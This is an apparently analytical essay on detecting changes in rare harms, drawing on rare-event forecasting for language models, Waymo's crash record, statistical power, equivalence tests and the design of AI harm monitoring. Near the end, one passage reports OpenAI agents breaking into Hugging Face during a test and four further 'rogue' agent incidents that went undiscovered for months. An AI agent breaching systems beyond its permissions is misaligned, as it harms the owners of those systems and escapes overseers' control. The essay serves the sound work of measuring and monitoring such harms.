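Angell and colleagues do this by sampling from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often. They weight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the copy. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary testing with the same number of samples would find no failures about 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. It has been demonstrated only on small open-weight models.

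In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing a harmful response, however small, and study how the highest probability grows as they add prompts. In their model, the logarithm of that highest probability shrinks toward zero by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in prompts.

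Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The natural logarithm of that chance rises from −13.8 to −9.2, which moves it a third of the way to zero. If it moves a third of the remaining way with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the chance is about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A company could learn from 1,000 prompts that a serious failure is likely at a larger scale, even if it has not seen one.

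The researchers tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they started with. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten may be good enough to warn a company about a danger, but it is far too imprecise to detect most trends. If the errors for two model versions were independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, comparing their forecasts would reliably detect a change in risk only if it were at least several hundredfold. Using the same prompts for both versions might cancel some of the error, but Jones and colleagues did not test this.

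The forecasts also assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study users who change their approach after a refusal, or who start using a model for new purposes. Either change could raise the real failure rate above the forecast even if the model stayed the same.

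## Self-driving cars, where exposure is measured in miles

Self-driving cars are a good test case because many of the problems described so far are smaller for them. One large operator publishes its mileage, US regulators require companies to report crashes, and human drivers provide a baseline. The data show that this operator's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but can't yet show whether they are involved in fewer deaths. A change in the cars' own safety would be detectable only if it were large.

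### How many miles a comparison needs

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that.

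Showing an improvement takes many more miles. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, it would need about 5 billion miles for 50% power and 11 billion for 80% power. For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion. Detecting an improvement in more common outcomes requires far fewer miles.

| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
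| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Detect a 20% improvement with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. But fleets have since grown. The robotaxi company Waymo drove about 51 million miles without a human driver in the second quarter of 2026. The difference from human drivers has also turned out to be much larger than 20%.

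A large difference takes much less data to detect. Suppose a fleet's true rate of some type of crash is 80% below the human rate, and the fleet drives far enough that human drivers would be expected to have 7.2 such crashes. Two or fewer crashes would be significantly low at the two-sided 5% level, and the fleet would have about an 82% chance of having that few.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed to detect an 80% reduction |
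|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 1.9 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 4.5 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 34 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 660 million |

The first three rates are Waymo's estimates for human drivers in the areas where it operates, and the last is Kalra and Paddock's national figure.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in five US areas. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance on streets other than freeways. The Poisson ranges below are calculated from its published totals and treat the human rate as exact, which makes little difference because the human data cover billions of miles.

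| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 0.18 | 0.15–0.21 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 0.18 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.01–0.15 |

The difference in common outcomes was clear years ago. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles that found an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury.

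The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (15 instead of 404) and 93% fewer with pedestrians (7 instead of 93). For front-to-rear collisions, the reduction was only 48% (88 instead of 169).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, analysed Waymo's crashes independently but relied on Waymo's mileage data. Its analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The institute found 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. With only 64 crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

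The results by city ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had just started. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two Austin figures measure different outcomes, but the early one was probably mostly noise.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to publish a separate comparison for deaths. Its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, so at most the three crashes in that category were fatal. If none were, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If all three were, the estimated rate would be about 1.1 and the upper limit about 2.9.

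The human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013 and 1.34 in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Comparing Waymo's record with this national rate is rough, because the national rate includes freeways and counts deaths, not crashes. Given Waymo's record, its death rate is unlikely to be several times the human rate, but the record doesn't establish that it is lower.

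If Waymo's true death rate were 95% below the human rate, about 340 million miles would probably be enough to show the difference. If it were 80% below, Waymo would need about 660 million miles, which it would reach in about two years at its recent pace.

So few deaths are expected that one crash can decide the result. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died after another car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Dallas is outside the five areas, but a similar death inside them would count against Waymo even if its car was not at fault.

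Researchers can also use frequent minor outcomes to estimate rare severe ones. Waymo's reduction is larger for serious injuries than for all injuries, so a lower death rate seems likely. But the ratio of minor to severe outcomes varies between drivers. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one, while Waymo has had 61. The human ratio would have predicted about ten serious crashes among Waymo's 183 injury crashes, but only three happened. For another system, the same method could underestimate the danger.

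Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, where human drivers would have had 13, but the difference isn't statistically significant. If most deaths came from crashes like these, the overall reduction of 82% would be a poor guide to the reduction in deaths.

Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but they can't reveal a fatal mistake that only software would make.

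### Whether the comparison is fair

A federal estimate is that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so it may understate its advantage on those measures.

Robotaxis also drive empty between rides, with nobody inside to get hurt. Jang examined driverless crashes above a set severity. Someone was injured in 44% of crashes when the self-driving car carried passengers and 14% when it was empty, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. The empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human-driven crashes.

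Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. This is a good answer because the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes. If crashes of empty cars had injured people as often as crashes of occupied cars, Waymo would have had about 56% more injury crashes, by Jang's figures. Even then, with no adjustment for under-reporting, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 59%.

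The human injury crash rate also varies by location, from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so Waymo weights it by where its cars drive. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are yearly averages. None of its five areas gets much snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads, and critics want more independent evaluations (Quartz, 2026).

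Zipper (2026) answered in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we don't know. That is right for self-driving cars in general, but the evidence on injuries in the areas where Waymo operates is now strong.

### Detecting a change in the cars themselves

It is much harder to tell whether Waymo is becoming safer or more dangerous, because its software keeps changing. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that calculations like Kalra and Paddock's assume that the system and its use stay the same. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that a big software change can bring new problems.

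Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. It says that splitting them would reduce statistical power, and that it evaluates each new version before release. But a combined total can hide a recent problem. If an update doubled the injury-crash rate over the latest 20 million miles, it would add about 13 crashes to the 183, and the reported reduction would fall from 82% to 81%.

Comparing one quarter with the next would be more revealing, but only for large changes. At Waymo's average rate, 51 million miles produce about 34 injury crashes. The comparison would reliably detect an increase only if the expected number rose to about 61, which is 80% higher. The rate of serious-injury crashes would have to rise more than sevenfold, even if the analyst knew the earlier rate exactly. It would then still be about 60% below the human rate. Kalra and Paddock anticipated this problem, noting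 that there are fewer failures to measure as the cars improve.

Crash data leave out traffic violations that don't cause a crash. Streetsblog NYC reports, for example, that Waymos in Austin and Atlanta have kept passing the extended stop arms of school buses as children got off. If such violations are common enough, counting them could reveal a bad software update sooner than counting crashes would.

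### A break in the crash reports

These comparisons rely on a 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. Counts from before and after 16 June 2025 are not directly comparable, because an amendment that took effect that day narrowed the requirement. The earlier version covered all such crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Companies can now leave out a minor crash if another vehicle hit theirs and the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000.

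This could remove many reports, because other drivers often run into self-driving cars at low speed. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports of the same crash by different companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* provides separate data files for the periods before and after the change.

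Analysts can avoid most of the break by counting only outcomes that companies had to report under both versions, such as airbag deployments. Counts of minor injuries are less reliable because NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) appears to exempt an injury that needs no hospital visit if another vehicle hit the self-driving car and caused little damage. Waymo, however, says companies must report every crash with an alleged injury.

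Towing is a poor measure of severity under either version. Jang found 791 crashes after which tow trucks removed only the self-driving car, and 159 after which they removed the other vehicle. Operators have cars towed when they can't resume driving on their own, damaged or not, so a change in that practice could look like a change in severity.

Consumer Reports criticised the amendment for dropping some reports while doing little about under-reporting by companies. IIHS says the system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Its researchers had to read and classify the reports themselves, and *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS findings, calls that method unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS wants NHTSA to require every company to disclose its mileage. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo supports the recommendations for stronger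 reporting.

### When a company doesn't publish its mileage

Without mileage from other companies, researchers have to estimate the industry's total. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* did this using Waymo's mileage and two figures for Waymo's share, 49% and 68%. The lower share gives a total 39% larger than the higher one does, which would greatly change any crash rate based on it.

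Jang used a substitute for mileage called quasi-induced exposure, which assumes that the more a car drives, the more often other drivers run into it. In the more severe rear-end crashes, self-driving cars hit the vehicle ahead 0.12 times as often as another vehicle hit them from behind (95% range 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1.

The mileage-based results in *Rise of the machines* imply a similar ratio. Per mile, Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Dividing the remaining 9% by the remaining 60% gives 0.15. But if other drivers hit Waymos 40% less often per mile, this substitute would underestimate Waymo's mileage by 40%.

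### Which conditions hold for chatbots and agents

AI companies can count conversations and agents' actions, as Waymo counts miles. But a conversation could be about a recipe or a suicidal crisis, so the total is a crude measure of exposure. Companies would need to count by subject, much as Waymo weights its comparison by area.

Airbags deploy automatically, which gives different car companies a similar event to count. An equivalent for AI is harder to find. A chatbot's worst effects often leave no automatic record. Agents come closest, because their logs can show that they deleted files, made a payment or bypassed an access restriction, even if nobody complains.

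Some agents can be compared with a human baseline. For example, a company could compare a coding agent with programmers doing the same work, if it also recorded the programmers' mistakes. Many chatbot uses have no clear human equivalent, but detecting a trend requires only a comparable earlier rate for the same system.

Waymo's software changes, but its task is still driving. Chatbots and agents gain new tools and uses, so their severe harms may come from abilities that earlier versions lacked. In that case, counts of minor harms from earlier versions would be a poor guide to the risk of severe harms from later ones.

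The new AI reporting laws mainly cover serious incidents. If the crash-reporting order had covered only deaths, Waymo's 271 million miles would have produced at most a handful of reports, too few to show whether its cars were safer than human drivers.

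## What a finding of no increase supports

A monitoring system that can't detect a rise in harm gives the same result as one that correctly finds no rise. Evans writes that environmental agencies set up monitoring on the premise that it will detect damage, then assume that if it detected none, none occurred. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. If the harm had risen, the monitoring system would probably have signalled a rise.
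2. The system gave no signal.
3. So the harm probably did not rise.

Anyone can check whether a monitoring system gave a signal, but few programs report the system's power, which is the probability that it would have detected a real rise. If power is low, concluding that harm did not increase is false reassurance, because the system would probably have given no signal whether or not harm had increased.

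Low power is common in programs that report no effect. Mapstone (1995), in *Scalable Decision Rules for Environmental Impact Studies*, describes reviewing many unpublished monitoring reports that had found no significant impact. In nearly all of them, the chance of missing a change of 80% to 100% was at least 40%. Evans cites a study of white perch in the Hudson River that had only about a 50% chance of detecting that the number of young fish had halved, even after 100 years of monitoring.

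### How much the lack of a signal tells us

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a harm is rising when the monitoring system has given no signal. Suppose that each harm is equally likely to be rising or not, so that 100 of 200 harms are rising, and that the false-alarm rate is 5%. With power of 0.13, the more likely figure for the survey that reported a stable spotted owl population, the system gives no signal for 87 of the rising harms and 95 of the others. The probability that a harm with no signal is rising is therefore 87 ÷ (87 + 95), or about 48%. With power of 0.9, it is 10 ÷ (10 + 95), or about 10%.

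| Power | Probability of a rise after no signal | Probability of a rise after a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 48% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 95% |

The conclusion also depends on how likely a rise seemed beforehand. If other evidence had made a rise 80% likely, a finding of no increase from a system with 0.9 power would lower that only to about 30%.

Power also depends on the size of the rise. With an average of 100 incidents a year, a comparison of two years would almost certainly detect a doubling, so the lack of a signal nearly rules one out. The same comparison would detect a 20% rise only about a quarter of the time, so the lack of a signal lowers a prior probability of 50% for such a rise to about 43%. A statement that monitoring "found no increase" is incomplete unless it says how large an increase the monitoring could have detected.

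These calculations assume that the reporting probability stayed the same, since a fall in reporting can hide a rise in harm.

### Reporting a null result

A confidence interval shows which changes are compatible with the data. Suppose a database records 12 incidents one year and 14 the next, a ratio of 1.17. For two Poisson counts *a* and *b*, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about √(1/*a* + 1/*b*), which is 0.39 here. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 2.5. "No significant increase" is an accurate summary, but the data are compatible with harm having halved or more than doubled.

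To claim that there was no important increase, an analyst needs an equivalence test. This test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the change is at least as large as a stated limit in either direction, and requires evidence against that assumption. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) describes a simple version. If the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within the limits, the analyst can reject a larger change at the 5% level. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided 5% tests, one for each limit.

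Harm monitoring often needs only the upper limit. The table sets it at a 25% increase, so the upper end of the 90% interval must be below 1.25.

| Incidents in each year | 95% interval for the ratio | Significant rise? | Upper end of 90% interval | Evidence that any rise is below 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, then 14 | 0.54–2.52 | No | 2.23 | No |
| 240, then 245 | 0.85–1.22 | No | 1.19 | Yes |
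| 2,400, then 2,640 | 1.04–1.16 | Yes | 1.15 | Yes |

The usual test gives the same result for the first two rows, but only the larger counts support a claim that harm was roughly stable. In the last row, harm has risen, but by less than the limit.

If harm has not changed, an analyst needs about 26 incidents in each period for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. Ruling out a 50% rise takes about 75, a 25% rise about 250, and a 10% rise about 1,360. The AI Incident Database's 233 incidents for 2024 are almost enough to rule out a 25% rise, but the 11 chatbot entries in Atherton's three-month batch are too few to rule out a doubling. Overdispersion makes the task harder. If the true level varies by 30% from year to year, comparing two years could not reliably rule out a rise much smaller than a tripling, however many incidents the database held.

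The analyst should choose the limit before seeing the data, based on how much extra harm would matter. Dixon and Pechmann (2005), in *A statistical test to show negligible trend*, proposed treating a wildlife trend as negligible if the population would take more than 20 years to double or halve, a change of less than about 3.5% a year. Of the four amphibian populations they tested, only one showed significant evidence of a negligible trend. The same limit could be far too strict for a new AI harm, or too lax for one that kills people.

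### Power calculated after the result

Some analysts interpret a null result by calculating "observed power", the power the test would have had if the true change equalled the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey show that observed power adds no information because the p-value fully determines it. A result exactly at the 5% threshold has observed power of about 50%, and a result with a higher p-value has less. For the rise from 12 to 14 incidents, the p-value is about 0.7 and the observed power about 7%.

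Evans recommends instead calculating the power to detect a size of change chosen in advance. If that power exceeds 80% and the test finds no significant change, he would accept that there was no such effect. Hoenig and Heisey object to this too, because it ignores how close the result came to significance.

Suppose a count rises from 100 to 127, which is not quite significant (p ≈ 0.07). The 95% interval for the increase runs from −2% to 65%, so a 60% rise is still compatible with the data. An analyst following Evans's rule would dismiss a rise that large, because the test had about 96% power to detect it. If the only possibilities were a 60% rise and no rise, with even prior odds, Bayes' rule would put the probability of the rise at about 4% given only that the result was not significant, but at about 53% given the two counts.

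Colegrave and Ruxton (2003) recommend reporting confidence intervals for null results instead of power calculated afterwards. But *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that the objection to observed power does not extend to every power analysis done after data collection. That is right when a company announces only that it "found no increase", because outsiders then have no counts from which to calculate an interval. The power to detect a rise of a stated size is then the best guide to how much the announcement means, though an interval is better if the company publishes its counts.

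### When weak monitoring does find a change

Low power also makes positive findings unreliable. If the true change is small and the data are noisy, only an unusually large estimate can reach significance. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) measures how much significant results exaggerate the true effect on average and how often they have the wrong sign. The average exaggeration is only 12% at 80% power, but it becomes a serious problem when power falls below about 50%. Wrong signs become a problem below about 10%.

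Their examples include a study that found a 17-point difference in voting preference between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. Opinion polls suggested that any true difference was unlikely to exceed 2 points, while the study's standard error was about 8 points. If the true difference was 2 points, the study had 6% power. A statistically significant result would have had a 24% chance of having the wrong sign and would have exaggerated the size of the difference 9.7-fold on average.

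An AI company could make the same mistakes about a safety measure. Suppose a harm averages 20 incidents a year and the company's new safeguard reduces that to 18. A comparison of two yearly counts has about 6% power to detect the change. If the first year's count was 20, the second would have to be about 9 or lower for the drop to be significant. The company would then announce that its safeguard had cut harm by more than half, when the true reduction was 10%. Nearly one in five significant results would show a rise, and the company might abandon a safeguard that worked.

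*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that Type S and Type M errors are less useful than researchers think for designing studies or interpreting results. It recommends testing against a minimum effect, and reporting either the smallest observed effect that would be significant or a bias-corrected estimate. These are sensible alternatives. In the safeguard example, telling readers that only an observed fall of 55% or more could be significant would be enough to warn them that the estimate was probably exaggerated. Publishing every estimate with its interval would also help, because the exaggeration comes from selecting significant results.

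### Who has to prove what

Decisions about a harm still have to be made when monitoring cannot show whether it is rising. Taylor and Gerrodette would protect rare species without waiting to detect a decline. The International Whaling Commission did the opposite in 1983, letting existing catches continue for whale populations without a statistically significant decline. According to Evans, an analysis published the following year showed that populations could fall by more than half with little chance of the monitoring detecting it.

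Evans proposes reversing the burden of proof where failing to detect harm would have very serious consequences. The people using a resource would have to show, with high-powered studies, that they were not damaging it. For an AI company, this could mean passing an equivalence test before expanding a product.

The case for waiting is that restrictions cause hardship, and some turn out to be unnecessary. Mapstone notes that a false alarm can close a factory or impose fishing quotas for no benefit. He also cites the counterargument that missing a real effect usually does more harm, because the damage is worse and the same economic hardship eventually follows.

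A reversed burden of proof can be very hard to meet for rare harms. Suppose a company's product causes a steady average of 12 incidents a year. If the company had to show from two yearly counts that harm had risen by less than 25%, it would fail about 87% of the time. A regulator that required such proof would block most products with harms this rare, even if they had become no more dangerous. If the regulator instead required proof of a rise before acting, nearly all of these products would stay in use, including many that had become more dangerous. The choice of null hypothesis largely determines the outcome when data are scarce, so regulators should justify it by the consequences of each kind of error.

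### Setting the significance level by the cost of errors

The same costs can determine how strong a signal should be before anyone acts. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* writes the expected cost of a test as

(1 − *P*) × *α* × *C*₀ + *P* × *β* × *C*₁.

In harm monitoring, *P* is the probability, before the test, that harm has risen, *α* is the false-alarm rate, *β* is the miss rate, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the losses from a false alarm and a miss. A stricter significance level lowers *α* but raises *β*. *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* (Mudge, Baker and colleagues, 2012) proposes choosing the level that minimises the combined loss, with *β* calculated for a change large enough to matter.

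The table applies this method to a harm that averages 100 incidents a year, using a one-sided test and even odds of a 25% rise.

| Relative cost | Best significance level | Power to detect a 25% rise |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm costs four times as much as a miss | 5% | 50% |
| Equal costs | 20% | 80% |
| A miss costs four times as much as a false alarm | 50% | 95% |

The conventional 5% significance level is best here only if a false alarm is about four times as bad as a miss. A 50% level means acting on any increase at all, which would be reasonable if the action were having someone read the incident reports, but reckless if it were withdrawing a popular product.

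Mapstone uses a slightly different rule, which sets the false-alarm rate at k times the miss rate when a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, it gives the same 20% level. If a miss is four times as bad, it gives about 37% instead of 50%.

Both methods give companies a reason to improve their monitoring. With a fixed 5% significance level, a company that wants to avoid restrictions does best with cheap monitoring that rarely detects anything. Under Mapstone's rule, weak monitoring also produces more false alarms, so the company bears some of the risk from the uncertainty. If the two types of error are weighted equally, four times as many incidents would reduce both error rates in the example from 20% to about 5%.

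It is difficult to agree on how serious a false alarm is compared with a missed increase. Mudge and colleagues would treat the two errors as equally serious unless there is a strong reason not to. Mapstone would also do so by default, and insists that everyone agree on the rule before collecting data. Otherwise a company could wait until it saw an unwelcome result and then argue for a strict threshold.

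### Reassuring claims about AI

There are few clear examples of people inferring from a low incident count that AI is safe, perhaps because the best-known counts have been rising. Some claims come close, such as Daniel Castro's in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026). He argues that there is no historical record from which to calculate the probability that AI will exterminate humanity, and that past fears, like a particle collider creating a black hole that swallows the Earth, never came true.

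Castro is right that the record can't justify an estimate of extinction risk such as 10%, but it can't justify a very low estimate either. If only systems more capable than today's could cause extinction, we would expect no such event so far whether the future risk was high or low. Castro does not claim that AI is harmless, and he supports testing and monitoring for fraud, cyberattacks and unexpected behavior. He opposes slowing development partly because progress brings benefits, including better tools for safety research, and a false alarm could delay them.

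In another example, Mills reported in September 2026 that some people at OpenAI saw its agents' break-in at Hugging Face as a one-off. They pointed to improved controls and the unusual nature of the test, so they were not relying only on a lack of other known cases. The following month, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. Forlini reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. During those months, the lack of known cases was weak evidence that none had occurred.

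The best claims to test concern jobs. A Yale Budget Lab report, quoted by Fortune (2026), called anxiety about AI's effects on today's labor market "largely speculative" because its data mostly showed stability across the economy. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found no systematic increase in unemployment among workers in highly exposed occupations since late 2022. According to Winsome Marketing, the researchers said they could clearly detect only a substantial effect, such as a doubling of unemployment.

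That makes the Anthropic result good evidence against a doubling but much weaker evidence against a smaller rise. If 3% of these workers had been unemployed, a rise to 6% would probably have shown up, but a rise to 3.5% might not have. The measure can also miss people who were never hired, because US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who can't find a first programming job, for example, doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

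More detailed data do show a change among young workers. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, describes a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found employment fell notably among early-career workers in exposed occupations such as software development and customer service. Employment among older workers in the same occupations stayed stable or grew. Anthropic also found suggestive evidence that hiring of young people has slowed.

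These findings don't prove that AI caused the decline. Brookings, which reported a similar economy-wide analysis, notes that a weakening labor market could also be hurting young workers. It also warns that its own result does not mean AI has had no impact. The data support the Yale lab's claim of no major disruption across the whole economy, but economy-wide figures have little power to detect harm confined to a small group, so they don't justify dismissing concern about AI's current effects as largely speculative.

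## Designing monitoring that could detect a change

Much of the low power described so far comes from relying on data that people collected for other purposes, such as news stories, thumbs-up ratings and unemployment statistics. A monitoring program has a better chance if its designers decide what it must detect before they collect anything. They can do this in six steps:

1. Name the harm and the decision that depends on it.
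2. State the smallest change that would alter the decision.
3. Choose a source of data whose errors are likely to stay the same.
4. Calculate the minimum detectable change. If it is too large, collect more data or choose another source.
5. Publish that figure before the results arrive.
6. Fix in advance which results will trigger which actions.

### A worked example: voice-clone fraud

In voice-clone fraud, a caller uses AI to imitate someone the victim knows and asks for money. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to make banks hold large payments to new recipients for a day. The hold would inconvenience many honest customers, so the regulator wants it only if the fraud is growing. It believes these callers target about 2% of adults a year, and it would act if the figure reached 3%. In a country with 250 million adults, that increase would mean 2.5 million more people targeted each year.

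Incident databases and police complaints would be poor sources for this decision because publicity affects how many reports each receives. A company that sells voice-cloning software can count the voices its customers clone, but it can't hear the calls made with them. A repeated survey reaches people who never complained, and the regulator can ask the same question in the same way every year.

The formula for comparing two failure rates also gives the size of the survey:

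*n* = 7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,800 people in each wave.

| People in each wave | Smallest detectable rise from 2% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | to about 4.2% |
| 3,800 | to 3% |
| 13,800 | to 2.5% |

These figures assume a simple random sample. Pollsters usually have to weight the answers because some groups respond less often than others. If weighting increased the variance by 50%, the regulator would need about 5,700 people per wave.

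Suppose the first survey finds exactly 2%. The regulator could then commit itself to these rules before the second one:

| Second survey | Conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 2.4% | Any rise is smaller than one percentage point | No hold; survey again next year |
| About 2.4% to 2.7% | Unclear | Survey more people soon, with a threshold that allows for repeated testing |
| Above about 2.7% | The fraud has grown | Introduce the hold |

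If the true share stays at 2%, the two surveys have about a 93% chance of ruling out a one-point rise. The regulator could therefore treat a low result as evidence against such a rise, which it couldn't do with a survey of 1,000.

A survey gives a misleading trend when people get better or worse at recognising the harm. After a burst of publicity, for example, more people might assume that an ordinary scam call used AI. If 1% of unaffected people began to answer yes for this reason, the result would rise from 2% to about 3% without any new fraud. Asking how the caller sounded and what they requested is safer than asking whether the caller used AI. No wording helps with harms that victims never notice, such as unfair rejection by a hiring system.

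### Keeping the measurement the same

**Random samples checked by people** reduce the reliance on victims' judgment. Banks could draw a random sample of reported phone scams and have investigators identify which involved a cloned voice. If the share rose from 20% to 30%, about 290 cases in each period would be enough to detect the change. The method fails if the list the sample is drawn from changes, for example because banks start recording failed attempts as well as losses. It also fails if cloned voices improve enough that investigators miss more of them.

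**Constant-effort tests** keep the amount of searching fixed. For example, testers could spend the same number of hours each quarter trying to clone volunteers' voices with popular tools. But this measures how easy cloning is, so it would miss an increase in fraud that came from more criminals using the same tools.

**Fixed panels of sites** record the same harm at the same places every year. The sites could be clinics that see patients harmed by chatbot advice, or schools where pupils make sexual deepfakes of one another. Comparing each site with its own earlier records removes much of the variation between sites.

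A study of a rare Brazilian frog shows how many sites a panel can need. The frog lives only inside bromeliads on one mountain summit, so Barata, Griffiths and Ridout (2017), in *The power of monitoring*, treated each of 143 plants as a site. With a 10% false-alarm rate, they had 82% power to detect a change of 30 percentage points in the share of plants with frogs. For a 15-point change, power was only 36%, and reaching 80% would have required 565 plants. Visiting the same plants more than three times added almost no power.

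The frog study also shows that a change of staff can create a false trend. On a single visit to an occupied plant, an experienced observer had a 61% chance of finding a frog, compared with 38% for an inexperienced one. Over three visits, the chances rise to 94% and 76%. Replacing the experienced observer with an inexperienced one would therefore cut the number of plants with recorded frogs by about 19%, even if every frog were still there. Barata and colleagues could correct for missed frogs because they visited each plant repeatedly. Similarly, training teachers in a panel of schools to recognise deepfakes could create a false rise. Panels can also mislead if the worst-affected sites drop out, or if staff become more careful because they are taking part.

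**An overlap period** helps when a method has to change. Suppose a bank is replacing the software that flags cloned voices and runs both versions on the same calls for three months. The old version flags 200 calls and the new one flags 260, and both flag 180 of the same calls. The new version flags 1.3 times as many, so the bank can divide later counts by 1.3 before comparing them with earlier ones. The 95% range for this ratio is about 1.19 to 1.42. Running the two versions on separate sets of calls would have widened it to about 1.08 to 1.56.

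Collecting more data after the overlap doesn't make the ratio more precise, and the ratio can also stop being correct. If the new software is better mainly at recognising one new cloning tool, the ratio will rise above 1.3 as that tool spreads, and dividing by 1.3 will no longer be enough.

### Estimating what every list missed

Ecologists often estimate the size of a population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of incidents.

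Suppose one list has 100 incidents and another has 80, with 40 in common. The second list contains 40% of the incidents on the first. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, its 80 entries imply a total of 200:

100 × 80 ÷ 40 = 200.

Together the lists contain 140 different incidents, so about 60 are missing from both. The 95% range for the total is roughly 170 to 230.

The main advantage for trends is that the estimate can allow for a change in reporting. Suppose the total stays at 200 the following year, but the organization running the first list hires more editors, and they find 150 incidents. The second list still has 80, and about 60 should now be on both. The estimate is 150 × 80 ÷ 60, which is again 200, even though the first list has grown by half. With lists like the original two, a year-to-year comparison would reliably detect a rise in the total from 200 to about 300.

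The calculation requires that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Lists based on the same news stories don't meet this requirement. If there were 400 incidents and only 200 made the news, two news-based lists could have the numbers above. The estimate of 200 would be the number of incidents in the news, half the true total. If the news covered twice as many of the 400 incidents, the estimate would double even though the number of incidents hadn't changed.

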